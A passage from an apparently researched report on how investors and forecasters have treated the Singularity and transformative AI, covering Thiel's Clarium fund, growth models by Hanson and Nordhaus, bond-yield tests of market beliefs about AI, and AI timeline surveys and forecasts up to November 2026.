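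jacksonw's own example, a vaccine that would help in a catastrophic pandemic, brings out the best part of Thiel's idea. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of a plague that would destroy civilisation, and a company has an even chance of developing a vaccine that stops it. The world survives without a plague in 60 per cent of cases and survives because of the vaccine in another 20. The company therefore saves the world, and presumably makes a fortune, in a quarter of the futures that survive. An investor who put the chance of the plague at only 2 per cent would expect this in about one surviving future in a hundred. Both investors ignore the worlds that end, but the one who takes the danger seriously will pay far more for the company.

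Thiel made a similar point in the essay when he called for a "New Defense" industry to protect against the spread of destructive technology, and criticised venture capitalists for neglecting it. In 2003 he had co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software to intelligence agencies and armed forces and was worth more than $400 billion at the end of 2025. Defense was the only sector he recommended because a surviving world would need it, and his judgment there was very good.

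The forecast of a single winner is harder for investors to use, because an entity powerful enough to take over the world would not have to pay its shareholders. jacksonw counts a sudden takeover by a well-meaning AI among the events that could wipe out existing investments. A good Singularity of that sort would be an apocalypse for investors by Thiel's definition, and they would have no more reason to bet on it than on the end of the world.

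Thiel's theory of bubbles gives an investor little help, because it doesn't identify which bubble to buy and can accommodate all three of the forecasts he made between 2007 and 2010. In 2007 he expected a series of booms and busts over the next ten or twenty years and guessed that the next would be "none of the above", meaning something no one had thought of. At the 2009 Summit, according to a report in The New Atlantis, he predicted that there would be no more bubbles for twenty years, because people had become too aware of them. In January 2010 he told *Wired* that the market was back in "irrational exuberance", perhaps worse than in 1999, when "at least" there had been a story about the future. The science writer Razib Khan noticed the change in *Peter Thiel thinks we're in irrational exuberance, crazy edition* and wondered whether he had misremembered the talk.

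### What happened to Clarium

When he gave the talk, Thiel was running Clarium Capital, a hedge fund he had founded in 2002. It was a global macro fund, meaning it bet on whole economies through markets such as currencies, interest rates and oil. O'Reilly's *The Dot-Commer*, a chapter from a book of interviews with fund managers, reports that Clarium returned more than 50 per cent after fees in both 2003 and 2005. The fund had bought government bonds and energy and bet against the dollar and shares.

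Most of these positions were bets on the long aftermath of the dot-com crash, and someone who had never heard of the Singularity could have made them. The bet against shares was the opposite of what the talk implied investors should do. Clarium's record is therefore evidence of how well Thiel traded in public markets, but it is little evidence of whether his argument was sound.

The fund gained about 58 per cent in the first half of 2008, as the price of oil soared. It lost 39 per cent in the second half, according to Gawker's *The Peter Thiel Bubble*, and finished the year down 4.5 per cent. *Looking back at Clarium's descent and Loeb's carbon cash* (Waite, 2011) attributed the reversal to a badly timed return to shares. Thiel then turned pessimistic again, and the fund lost 25.2 per cent in 2009, while share prices recovered, and about 23 per cent in 2010.

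Clients who stayed in Clarium from the peak in mid-2008 had lost 65 per cent by the end of 2010, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Spear's' *B'berg* (2011). Those invested since the start of 2008 had lost about 45 per cent, while an S&P 500 index fund lost about 8 per cent over the same three years, including dividends. Together, losses and withdrawals reduced Clarium's assets by about 90 per cent from their peak of $7.2 billion.

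The statistician Andrew Gelman (2011), in *Thiel update*, quoted the financial journalist Felix Salmon, who thought that Thiel's calls had been right and that volatility and weak risk management had undone the fund. That is fair for 2008, since Thiel had foreseen the housing crash, but too kind for 2009, when the fund was pessimistic during a large market rise. In the last footnote of his essay, Thiel had rejected the same excuse for the big macro funds of the 1990s. He denied that tactical blunders and poor risk controls had caused their failure, and said they had not been "macro" enough.

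He did far better with private companies. He invested $500,000 in Facebook as its first outside investor and, according to Axios, made roughly $1 billion when he sold in 2012. His early investment in DeepMind was also part of his private investing. In 2011 Clarium itself planned to put more of its money into private technology companies, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in The Reformed Broker's *My broker called and told me that Europe is overblown*. These investments fit the talk's point about a single enormous winner. The essay had also warned that hardly any of the new internet companies had sold shares to the public, so ordinary investors could not have followed him.

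Thiel did not hold even his Facebook shares as a firm believer in extreme outcomes would. *Competition is for losers*, in the London Review of Books, points out that he sold shares early because he thought them overvalued, and that the price later rose tenfold. It concludes that Thiel is "like almost everyone else, a nervous investor".

### A future that came too slowly

After the crash of 2008, Thiel began to worry more about too little technology than about runaway technology. In his talk at the 2009 Summit, listed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as "Macroeconomics and Singularity", he treated a Singularity that arrives too late as the worst danger. Forbes (2009) reported that he called the Singularity the most important economic, political and technological question. Two hedge fund managers told the magazine they had flown in from London just for the weekend's conference.

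He argued in the talk that the financial crisis was really a technology crisis. All credit is a claim on the future, because lenders expect borrowers to grow rich enough to repay. If lenders everywhere are in trouble at once, they must have been wrong about growth. An income that grows by 3 per cent a year is 2.4 times as large after thirty years, but at 1 per cent it is only 1.35 times as large, and a debt that is easy to repay in the first case may be crushing in the second. Thiel applied this to housing in an interview with National Review, saying that markets had assumed prices would always rise, which was probably true only in a world of massive growth.

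This became his thesis of technological stagnation, which Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014) says he had been arguing since about 2008. In his view, computers kept improving, but energy, transport and medicine had mostly fallen short of the hopes of the 1960s. In 2011 his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, complained, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", referring to the length limit for a Twitter message. At the Singularity Summit that autumn, the economist Tyler Cowen gave a talk and debated stagnation with Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president. Cowen had just published *The Great Stagnation*.

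The thesis fits the record of productivity after 2005 much better than Kurzweil's forecast of doubling growth does. It explains the crash less convincingly. Banks had lent to people who could not have repaid at any plausible rate of growth, and had borrowed so heavily themselves that modest losses could bankrupt them. Slow growth would also have been a reason to expect low interest rates and hold long-term government bonds, as Clarium had done in its early years.

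Thiel believed that the good outcome still required fast progress, and that somebody had to pay for the neglected parts of it. His foundation's Breakout Labs programme supported 19 young companies in two years, according to Fortune. One of them received $350,000 to grow leather and meat from animal cells.

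## What would market prices look like if investors expected the Singularity?

Thiel's argument was advice for a single investor. If most investors expected the Singularity within a few decades, the clearest sign would probably be very high real interest rates, because people who expect to be rich or dead by then have little reason to save. Real rates were fairly high in early 2000 and much lower by the end of 2025, but neither rate was near the level the standard theory predicts. This is weaker evidence than it looks that investors did not expect the Singularity, because a moderate chance of it would barely move the rate, and the theory assumes that bond buyers would share in the new wealth.

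### Two models from 1998

Hanson worked out part of this theory a few months before he organised the debate about Vinge. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) treated explosive growth as a question of supply and demand for investment capital. Technology determines how many worthwhile projects need capital, and human nature determines what return savers ask for supplying it. He wrote the savers' side as

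r = p + a × g,

where r is the real return on investment, p is the rate at which people discount the future, and g is the growth of consumption per person. The coefficient a measures how strongly people prefer an even level of consumption. If it is high, people who expect to be richer later need a large reward for giving up money now.

Hanson derived p from an evolutionary argument. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should favour parents who value a resource in the next generation half as much as the same resource today. With a generation of 23 years, that gives a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. If a is 1 and growth is 2 per cent, the return is 5 per cent.

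The whole economy, including its growing population, expands at the rate of return multiplied by the share of their returns that investors plough back. In 1995 that share was about 68 per cent. If population grows at 1.4 per cent a year, as it did then, the two equations give these results:

| Share of returns reinvested | Growth per person | Rate of return |
|---|---|---|
| 68 per cent (1995) | 2 per cent | 5 per cent |
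| 80 per cent | 5 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 13 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 29 per cent | 32 per cent |

At the top of the table, people's impatience limits growth. Better technology mainly leads them to save more and hardly changes the return. Near the bottom, people already reinvest almost everything, so only the world's wealth limits investment, and growth can be very fast.

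A single brilliant invention would probably not move the economy from the slow mode to the fast one. For most projects, nobody owns the right to try them in advance, so rivals race to be first, starting as soon as a project promises an ordinary return, and the race uses up the extra profit. Hanson's examples were the race to supply the operating system for personal computers, which Microsoft won, and the many attempts to create a film series as popular as Batman. To raise the general rate of return, a technology must improve the worst project that anybody still finds worth funding, which means improving almost every kind of capital at once. Even free electricity would do little in the short run, because consumers pay mostly for its delivery. Hanson gave the Extropians a short version of this argument in *Why growth may stay slow* (1998).

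He estimated that investors reinvested 13 per cent of their returns in 1750, and if the share kept rising at the same pace, it would approach 100 per cent around 2150. This projection extends a line through four rough estimates, the earliest of which uses data from two countries.

A machine that can do any human job is the obvious candidate for a technology broad enough to meet Hanson's condition. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson asked what such machines would do to growth and wages. He assumed that labour contributed 25 per cent of output, ordinary computers 2 per cent and other capital 50 per cent, while technology improved by 1 per cent a year and population grew by 1.5 per cent. Computer prices halved every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year. The model then gives

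growth = (technology + labour share × population growth + computer share × fall in computer prices) / (1 − other capital's share − computer share).

Before machines can replace workers, the growth rate is (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 35) / 0.48, or about 4.3 per cent a year, and the economy doubles every 16 years. Once they can, labour's 25 per cent share moves to computers. The growth rate becomes (1 + 0.27 × 35) / 0.23, or about 45 per cent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

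Wages rise with output at first, because computers do a few jobs and make the jobs people still do more valuable. But once employers can buy a machine for any job, they won't pay a person more than the machine costs, and wages halve every two years along with computer prices. If people still insist on having humans do jobs worth 5 per cent of output, wages keep rising and the economy doubles every 27 months. Otherwise, people can prosper only by owning capital.

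The result depends on computer prices continuing to fall at the same pace once computers make up most of the economy. Hanson's dates also vary widely. This paper cites his work on growth modes, which gave a median estimate of about 2025 for when the economy would start doubling every one or two years. That is 125 years earlier than the date in the savings paper.

### Rich or dead

Three economists, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, turned the savers' equation into a test of what markets believe. They published it online in January 2023 and as an academic paper that November. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, considered two extreme outcomes. In one, AI raises the growth of world output to more than 30 per cent a year. In the other, it kills everyone. With the risk of extinction written as a separate term, their formula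 is

real interest rate = ρ + δ + a × g,

where ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and a and g mean the same as in Hanson's equation. Someone who will be many times richer in twenty years gains little from an extra dollar then, and someone who will be dead gains nothing. Both would rather spend now, so borrowers have to offer more to attract their savings.

Suppose impatience is 1 per cent and a is 1. If people expect growth of 1 per cent and no extinction, the real rate is 2 per cent. If they expect growth of 30 per cent instead, it is 31 per cent. If they expect growth of 1 per cent but a 10 per cent yearly risk of extinction, it is 12 per cent. Both the good outcome and the bad one raise the rate, so an observer doesn't need to know which one investors expect, and this is the main attraction of the test.

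Most estimates of a lie between 0.5 and 5. Chow and colleagues measured it by comparing real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years across 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, which puts a at about 0.5. At that value, growth of 30 per cent would still imply a real rate of 16 per cent.

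The direction of this relationship was consistent, but growth expectations explained less than a tenth of the variation in rates in most of the comparisons, and never more than 27 per cent. The forecasts also covered only ordinary growth, so nobody knows whether the same coefficient would apply at 30 per cent growth. The paper predicts that a change that large would outweigh every other influence on rates.

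There is less evidence that people cut their saving when they expect to die sooner, and most of it concerns individuals. In Malawi, families saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, people tended to save less where more of them feared nuclear war, but the countries differed in many other ways that might explain this.

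The figure of 31 per cent assumes that investors are certain. Suppose instead that they see some chance of growth jumping from 1 to 30 per cent in twenty years, or of extinction at that point. The same assumptions then give these real yields on a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years:

| Chance of the event | Yield if the event is 30 per cent growth | Yield if the event is extinction |
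|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 4.1 per cent | 4.3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 8.3 per cent | 9.7 per cent |
| Certain | 11.7 per cent | Nobody would lend |

A safe bond is most useful in a future where nothing extraordinary happens. A buyer who sees a 10 per cent chance of the Singularity will pay only slightly less for the bond, because it would still be useful in the other 90 per cent of cases. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors are not convinced the Singularity is coming, but they do little to show that investors think it impossible.

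### The yields of 2000 and 2025

In early 2000, ten-year and thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds both yielded about 4.3 per cent a year. The ten-year yield was 1.6 per cent by the end of 2022 and about 1.9 per cent at the end of 2025, when the thirty-year yield was about 2.6 per cent. In *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*, Sumner (May 2026) noted that extremely high rates had still not appeared.

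Taken literally, the table would mean that investors in 2000 thought explosive growth by the 2020s slightly more likely than not, and that by 2025 they had become much more sceptical. Hardly anyone would describe the two periods that way. Under the same formula, a simpler explanation for the 4.3 per cent is that investors were sure of ordinary growth of 3.3 per cent per person. That would match the more cautious New Economy forecasts, but it proved far too high, as US output per person grew by less than 1 per cent a year over the next decade.

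Yields were also high in 2000 for other reasons. The Federal Reserve was raising short-term rates to cool the boom. The Treasury had been selling inflation-protected bonds for only three years, and buyers wanted compensation because the bonds were hard to trade. Similar British bonds paid only about 2 per cent, partly because regulations encouraged pension funds to hold them. A Singularity would affect both countries, so the gap between their yields must have had other causes. A similar gap existed at the end of 2022, when the British ten-year yield was −0.2 per cent.

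The yields of 2025 are just as ambiguous. If ordinary growth is 1 per cent, a thirty-year yield of 2.6 per cent is consistent with about a one-in-six chance that growth explodes after twenty years. If ordinary growth is 1.6 per cent, the same yield is consistent with no chance of an explosion. Economists cannot forecast ordinary growth over thirty years accurately enough to tell which explanation is right.

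Government borrowing also affects the long-run real interest rate. According to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), one American policymaker expected large deficits to push the rate up, while Fed governor Stephen Miran argued that recent policies such as higher tariffs were pushing it down. Fed officials have also debated how AI affects the rate. It has risen since the pandemic, but neither AI news nor budget news explains the rise, judging by how bond prices moved when the news arrived.

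The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of the Singularity in economic statistics instead of interest rates. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he built a model in which growth explodes if information technology can easily replace other inputs. Well before that happens, productivity growth should speed up, capital should take a rising share of national income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Most of the signs he tested for were absent, and the others were changing so slowly that he put a Singularity roughly a century or more away. His data predates the recent advances in AI, and Chow and colleagues point out that his model is one of many possible models.

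### Whose growth?

In the formula, g is the growth that bond buyers expect in their own consumption, which can differ widely from the growth of the economy. In Hanson's model of machine intelligence, people who live on wages may become poorer while output doubles every 18 months. If they expect this, they will save more and accept a lower interest rate.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, predicted that interest rates would rise well before transformative AI arrived, as people competed to accumulate the wealth that would determine their place afterwards (Maresca 2025). A year later he built a model in which some people own most of the risky assets and others depend more on wages and safe bonds. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in this model rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year, the safe interest rate falls almost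 to zero, and the extra return on shares rises from 6 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Investors in such a world could be certain that transformative AI was coming without bond yields showing any sign of it.

Another objection, made in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that "economic growth" is not one thing. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that people may value future money highly even when they expect to be rich, if new products give them something to spend it on. Anyone who expects to spend money in, say, 2045 on the life-extending medicine that Kurzweil predicted has a strong reason to save, however rich they will be by then. Growth that enriches everyone equally also doesn't make an extra dollar less useful to people who care only about keeping up with their neighbours.

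Chow and colleagues accept that these last two cases would break the link between growth and interest rates. They reply that the prospect of extinction would still raise rates in both, and that the link survives as long as people care at least partly about their absolute standard of living. This reply works better against envy than against new products, since many believers expected to buy one such product, longer life.

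### What happens when a new model comes out

A bond yield at any one time reflects everything that affects the economy, including AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how yields changed around AI news. The 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They measured US bond yields from thirty trading days before each release to thirty days after it. To see how much yields could change by chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

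Bond yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. The decline usually began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models. Over a window of fifteen days on either side of the release, chance would produce a result this strong about 4 per cent of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. Over the full window the figure was 13 per cent, which is not strong evidence.

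Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group. Chance would produce that result less than 1 per cent of the time over the shorter window and 4 per cent of the time over the longer one. The pattern held when they left out any single release, though it became less certain when they left out two or three.

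Investors therefore seem to respond to AI progress, but their beliefs are hard to infer. In the simplest model, each release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points, or 2.9 points in total. The second explanation can't be right on its own, because the chance could only have fallen that far if it was at least 2.9 per cent a year in 2022, or nearly 60 per cent over thirty years. That alone would have put the real yield above 2.9 per cent, but it was 1.6 per cent.

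There are several other explanations for lower yields. In Maresca's second model, good news for AI is bad news for holders of safe bonds. The gains may also go to rich households that save most of what they receive and so have more to lend. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that faster growth would make it easier for the government to pay its debts, so lenders accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this last explanation, because the price of insurance against an American default did not fall around the releases. The first two explanations depend on AI investors getting richer, but neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved in a clear pattern around the same dates.

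The results also depend on which model releases are studied. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open models, which anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields rose around the release of open models and fell around the release of closed ones, so the overall effect of AI news may be small. If open models spread the gains more widely, bond buyers may expect to benefit from them, which would fit the formula, but this explanation is a guess about a short period.

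### Shares as a signal and as insurance

In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain why they look for belief in the Singularity in interest rates rather than share prices. A share becomes worthless if everyone dies, the winning company may not be listed, and a government may seize its profits. Faster growth also raises the rate at which investors discount future profits.

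If dividends grow as fast as consumption and there is no risk, a share's price depends on the gap between the discount rate and dividend growth, which is ρ + (a − 1) × g. When a is 1, growth cancels out, and the price is the same whether people expect growth of 1 per cent or 30. When a is 2, raising growth from 1 to 3 per cent widens the gap from 2 to 4 per cent and halves the price. Faster growth makes shares more valuable, as Kurzweil assumed when he predicted that prices would triple, only if a is below 1. When a is 0.5, the same rise in growth would make the price unlimited.

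Shares in AI companies could rise even if the rest of the market did not, and investors might want them most if they fear the Singularity. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, modelled AI shares as insurance against losing one's livelihood to machines. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from his outline. He selected the best of several drafts, corrected some errors by hand, and admitted in the preface that one proposition, on whether people would try to block AI, is wrong as written. The error does not affect the results on share prices.

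In the model, a bad Singularity raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's share of it in half, which leaves the household with 75 per cent of what it had before. Private owners of AI companies take most of the gain, and the household cannot buy into those companies. It can buy listed AI shares, whose dividends more than triple in the same event, while the dividends of other companies rise by only a fifth. Money is worth about three times as much to the household after such a loss, so it pays extra for shares that do well then. The model gives the following prices, as multiples of the yearly dividend:

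| Yearly chance of a Singularity | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 per cent | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1 per cent | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1 per cent, with a one in five risk that it causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1 per cent annual chance of the Singularity is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others. The possibility of extinction narrows the difference, because investors who die cannot benefit from the insurance that AI shares provide.

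Chen's model shows that investors could pay high prices for AI shares without being optimistic about AI, but not that they actually buy the shares for protection. They might pay the same prices because they expect large profits. The model's price-to-dividend ratios are also far below real ones, since the S&P 500 trades at more than 80 times its dividends. If the gains from AI go mainly to private companies, as Chen assumes, listed shares will replace only part of a lost wage.

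### Why believers might not move the price

All these tests measure investors' beliefs, weighted by how much money each investor is willing to bet. Chow and colleagues therefore concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly underestimating it. Anyone who expects it soon has to explain why other investors haven't corrected such a large mistake.

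Few investors may have thought about the Singularity, as McCluskey suggested in March 2000. Professional investors compete to predict next year's profits, and an error about the 2040s won't lose them money for a long time. A reader of Chow and colleagues' essay on share prices pointed out that nobody pays an analyst to estimate whether the chance of the world ending is 1 or 10 per cent so that clients can decide to spend their money now. Competition should therefore correct the price of one share relative to another better than it corrects the general level of interest rates.

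Investors who correctly expect the Singularity would also find it hard to profit. The obvious bet is to sell borrowed thirty-year bonds. If yields rise from 2.6 to 4.6 per cent soon afterwards, the price of a bond with a single payment at maturity falls by about 44 per cent. But if other investors notice nothing until the Singularity itself, the profit arrives when the believer is already rich or about to die. Until then, the believer has to pay interest to the bonds' owners and put up more money whenever bond prices rise.

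The reply is that the bet pays as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be years before any Singularity. AI progress since 2022 has given them many occasions to do so. This reply works for someone who can predict when opinion will change. If the Extropians who discussed higher interest rates in 2000 had made the bet then, they would have waited more than twenty years and lost money.

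Believers can also gain by borrowing to spend, even if no one else comes to agree with them. Someone who borrows $100,000 at a real rate of 3 per cent and repays it all after thirty years owes about $243,000 in today's money. After ten years of growth at 30 per cent a year, average incomes would be nearly fourteen times as high, and anyone who shared in that growth could easily repay the debt. If enough people borrowed like this, interest rates would rise. But banks lend against a house or a salary, so each believer can borrow only a little. A believer who is wrong will have to repay the debt in old age from an ordinary income.

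Interest rates would therefore reflect a belief in the Singularity only if it were widespread among people with large savings. Companies' spending may be a better guide to what the people building AI expect. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 study by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that the amounts American technology companies are investing in AI make sense only if output is likely to grow very fast. However, Wachter and Wachter found the forecast implied by this spending highly uncertain.

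## How do the forecasts made around 2000 compare with later forecasts of transformative AI?

Later forecasters mostly predicted narrower events than the Singularity, such as machines doing every job better than people, and attached probabilities to their dates. In surveys from 2016 and 2022, AI researchers gave such machines a 50% chance of existing by about 2060, much later than the dates Vinge and Kurzweil had given. Forecast dates have since become earlier. By November 2026, one group expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, two years before Kurzweil's date for a machine passing the Turing test.

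### New names for the event

Economists studied bond yields for signs of belief in "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky defined the term for Open Philanthropy in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of this within twenty years. The definition depends on AI's effect on the world, so a system that ran laboratories brilliantly but could not hold a conversation might qualify, while a perfect imitation of a human mind would not if it were too expensive to use. Hanson had made the same historical comparison in 1998 in his work on modes of growth.

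"Singularity" was a poor name for an event whose date people wanted to forecast. It covered at least three claims, and Vinge's version concerned what people would be unable to understand, so it was unclear how anyone would tell that it had happened. The Singularity Institute also had a practical reason to drop the word. When it sold its Summit, it agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University.

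Forecasters now use several terms, and each gives a different date:

- High-level machine intelligence, in the survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, is a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. Later surveys use the same name for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, but there is no agreed test for it.
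- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

Two forecasts can therefore give nearly the same year for very different events. Kurzweil expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In Kurzweil's account, that should happen well before 2045.

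The same researchers also gave very different dates for what looks like one event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that they put even odds on machines doing every task better than people by 2047, but on all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116. If a machine can do every task in a job better than a person, the job can hardly take another 69 years to become automatable. People seem to imagine something harder when they read "occupations" than when they read "tasks", and dates that depend so much on wording are a weak basis for any plan.

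### What AI researchers expected

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Fewer than a third of those invited replied, and some respondents came from AGI conferences, whose participants were more likely to think AGI possible.

AI Impacts has since surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022 and 2,778 for 2023. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. For the automation of all occupations, the dates were 2138, 2164 and 2116.

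Expected dates therefore moved later before they moved earlier, but only the answers about occupations show this clearly. The survey after Müller and Bostrom's asked about a harder achievement, so the change from the 2040s to 2061 is not clear evidence of a delay. Comparing the surveys with the forecasts made around 2000 is even less reliable, because Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil were enthusiasts who volunteered their dates, and nobody ran a similar survey of ordinary AI researchers at the time. Some enthusiasts never changed their forecasts. In 2011, for example, DeepMind's Shane Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and he repeated the date in 2023.

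The survey dates also depend on calculations that readers rarely see. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher supplies only three pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst fits a curve to each set and then combines the curves. Suppose one researcher is sure that the machines will exist by 2040 and two are sure that they won't. The mean probability for 2040 is 33 per cent, while the median is zero.

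### From running a brain to training one

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, revived Moravec's method to estimate when a company could afford to train a transformative model. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated when a cheap computer could run as fast as a brain. Cotra changed the question because training a neural network takes far more computing than using it for one second.

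Cotra started by assuming that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is between Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow up and learn a profession, and in that time the brain performs about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra thought this figure was probably far too low for training a neural network, which needs much more experience than a child does. Her highest estimate was the computing done by the nervous systems of all animals over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to figures in between, which she derived from how much more data a network needs as it gets larger.

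The extremes differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 doublings, whereas the brain estimates of the 1990s differed by about ten doublings. Cotra then projected that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two or three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 per cent of American output. Together these projections gave a median date of about 2050 for AI that could make the world economy grow roughly ten times as fast, at 20 to 30 per cent a year.

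By 2022 companies had trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations without transforming the economy, so the lowest estimate was too low. That year Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she now thought a model able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the economy.

Forecasters on Metaculus changed their estimates more. On average, they put AGI about fifty years away in 2020 and about five years away by early 2025. Most of that shift came after the public release of language models that could write and program.

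### AI 2027

In March 2025 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published a trend in the length of software tasks that models can complete. Its researchers measured a task's length by how long it took skilled people. They found that the length models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, models that managed one-hour tasks would manage 32-hour tasks about three years later. This measure includes improvements in software. The main weakness of Moravec's and Kurzweil's graphs, which counted operations per second, was that they left those improvements out.

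A month later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how companies might automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the AI Futures Project to write it. The title gave the year the authors thought most likely, though readers often took it as their median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before publication, that his co-authors' medians were later, and that the scenario was faster than about 80 per cent of the futures they considered.

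*AI 2027* included enough numbers for its predictions to be checked fairly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75 per cent. They had already pushed back their dates. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to program by itself in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

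The forecasts then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August the group had less trust in METR's measurements of task length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knew what length of task an AI must manage before it can replace a programmer. They preferred to measure how many times as fast programmers work with AI, subtract one, and extrapolate how the result doubles over time. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the result is 0.5. After one doubling it is 1, which means they work twice as fast.

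Most other forecasters had expected slower progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of AI progress with several groups' forecasts. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting politics, underestimated it most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

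The largest error was in research mathematics. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which gives his forecast a penalty of 0.86 out of a possible 1. A forecast of 50 per cent would get 0.25. Vinge's forecast cannot be scored this way because he wrote "surprised if" rather than giving a probability.

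Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on output or employment. So transformative AI, as Karnofsky defined it, had not arrived, although machines had done things that most researchers had thought were decades away.

### November 2026

The newest forecasts start from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The study ran from August to October 2026, and METR had access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

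This kind of evidence was missing from the 1998 debate, but it covers about a year at one company, and mostly tasks with clear right answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

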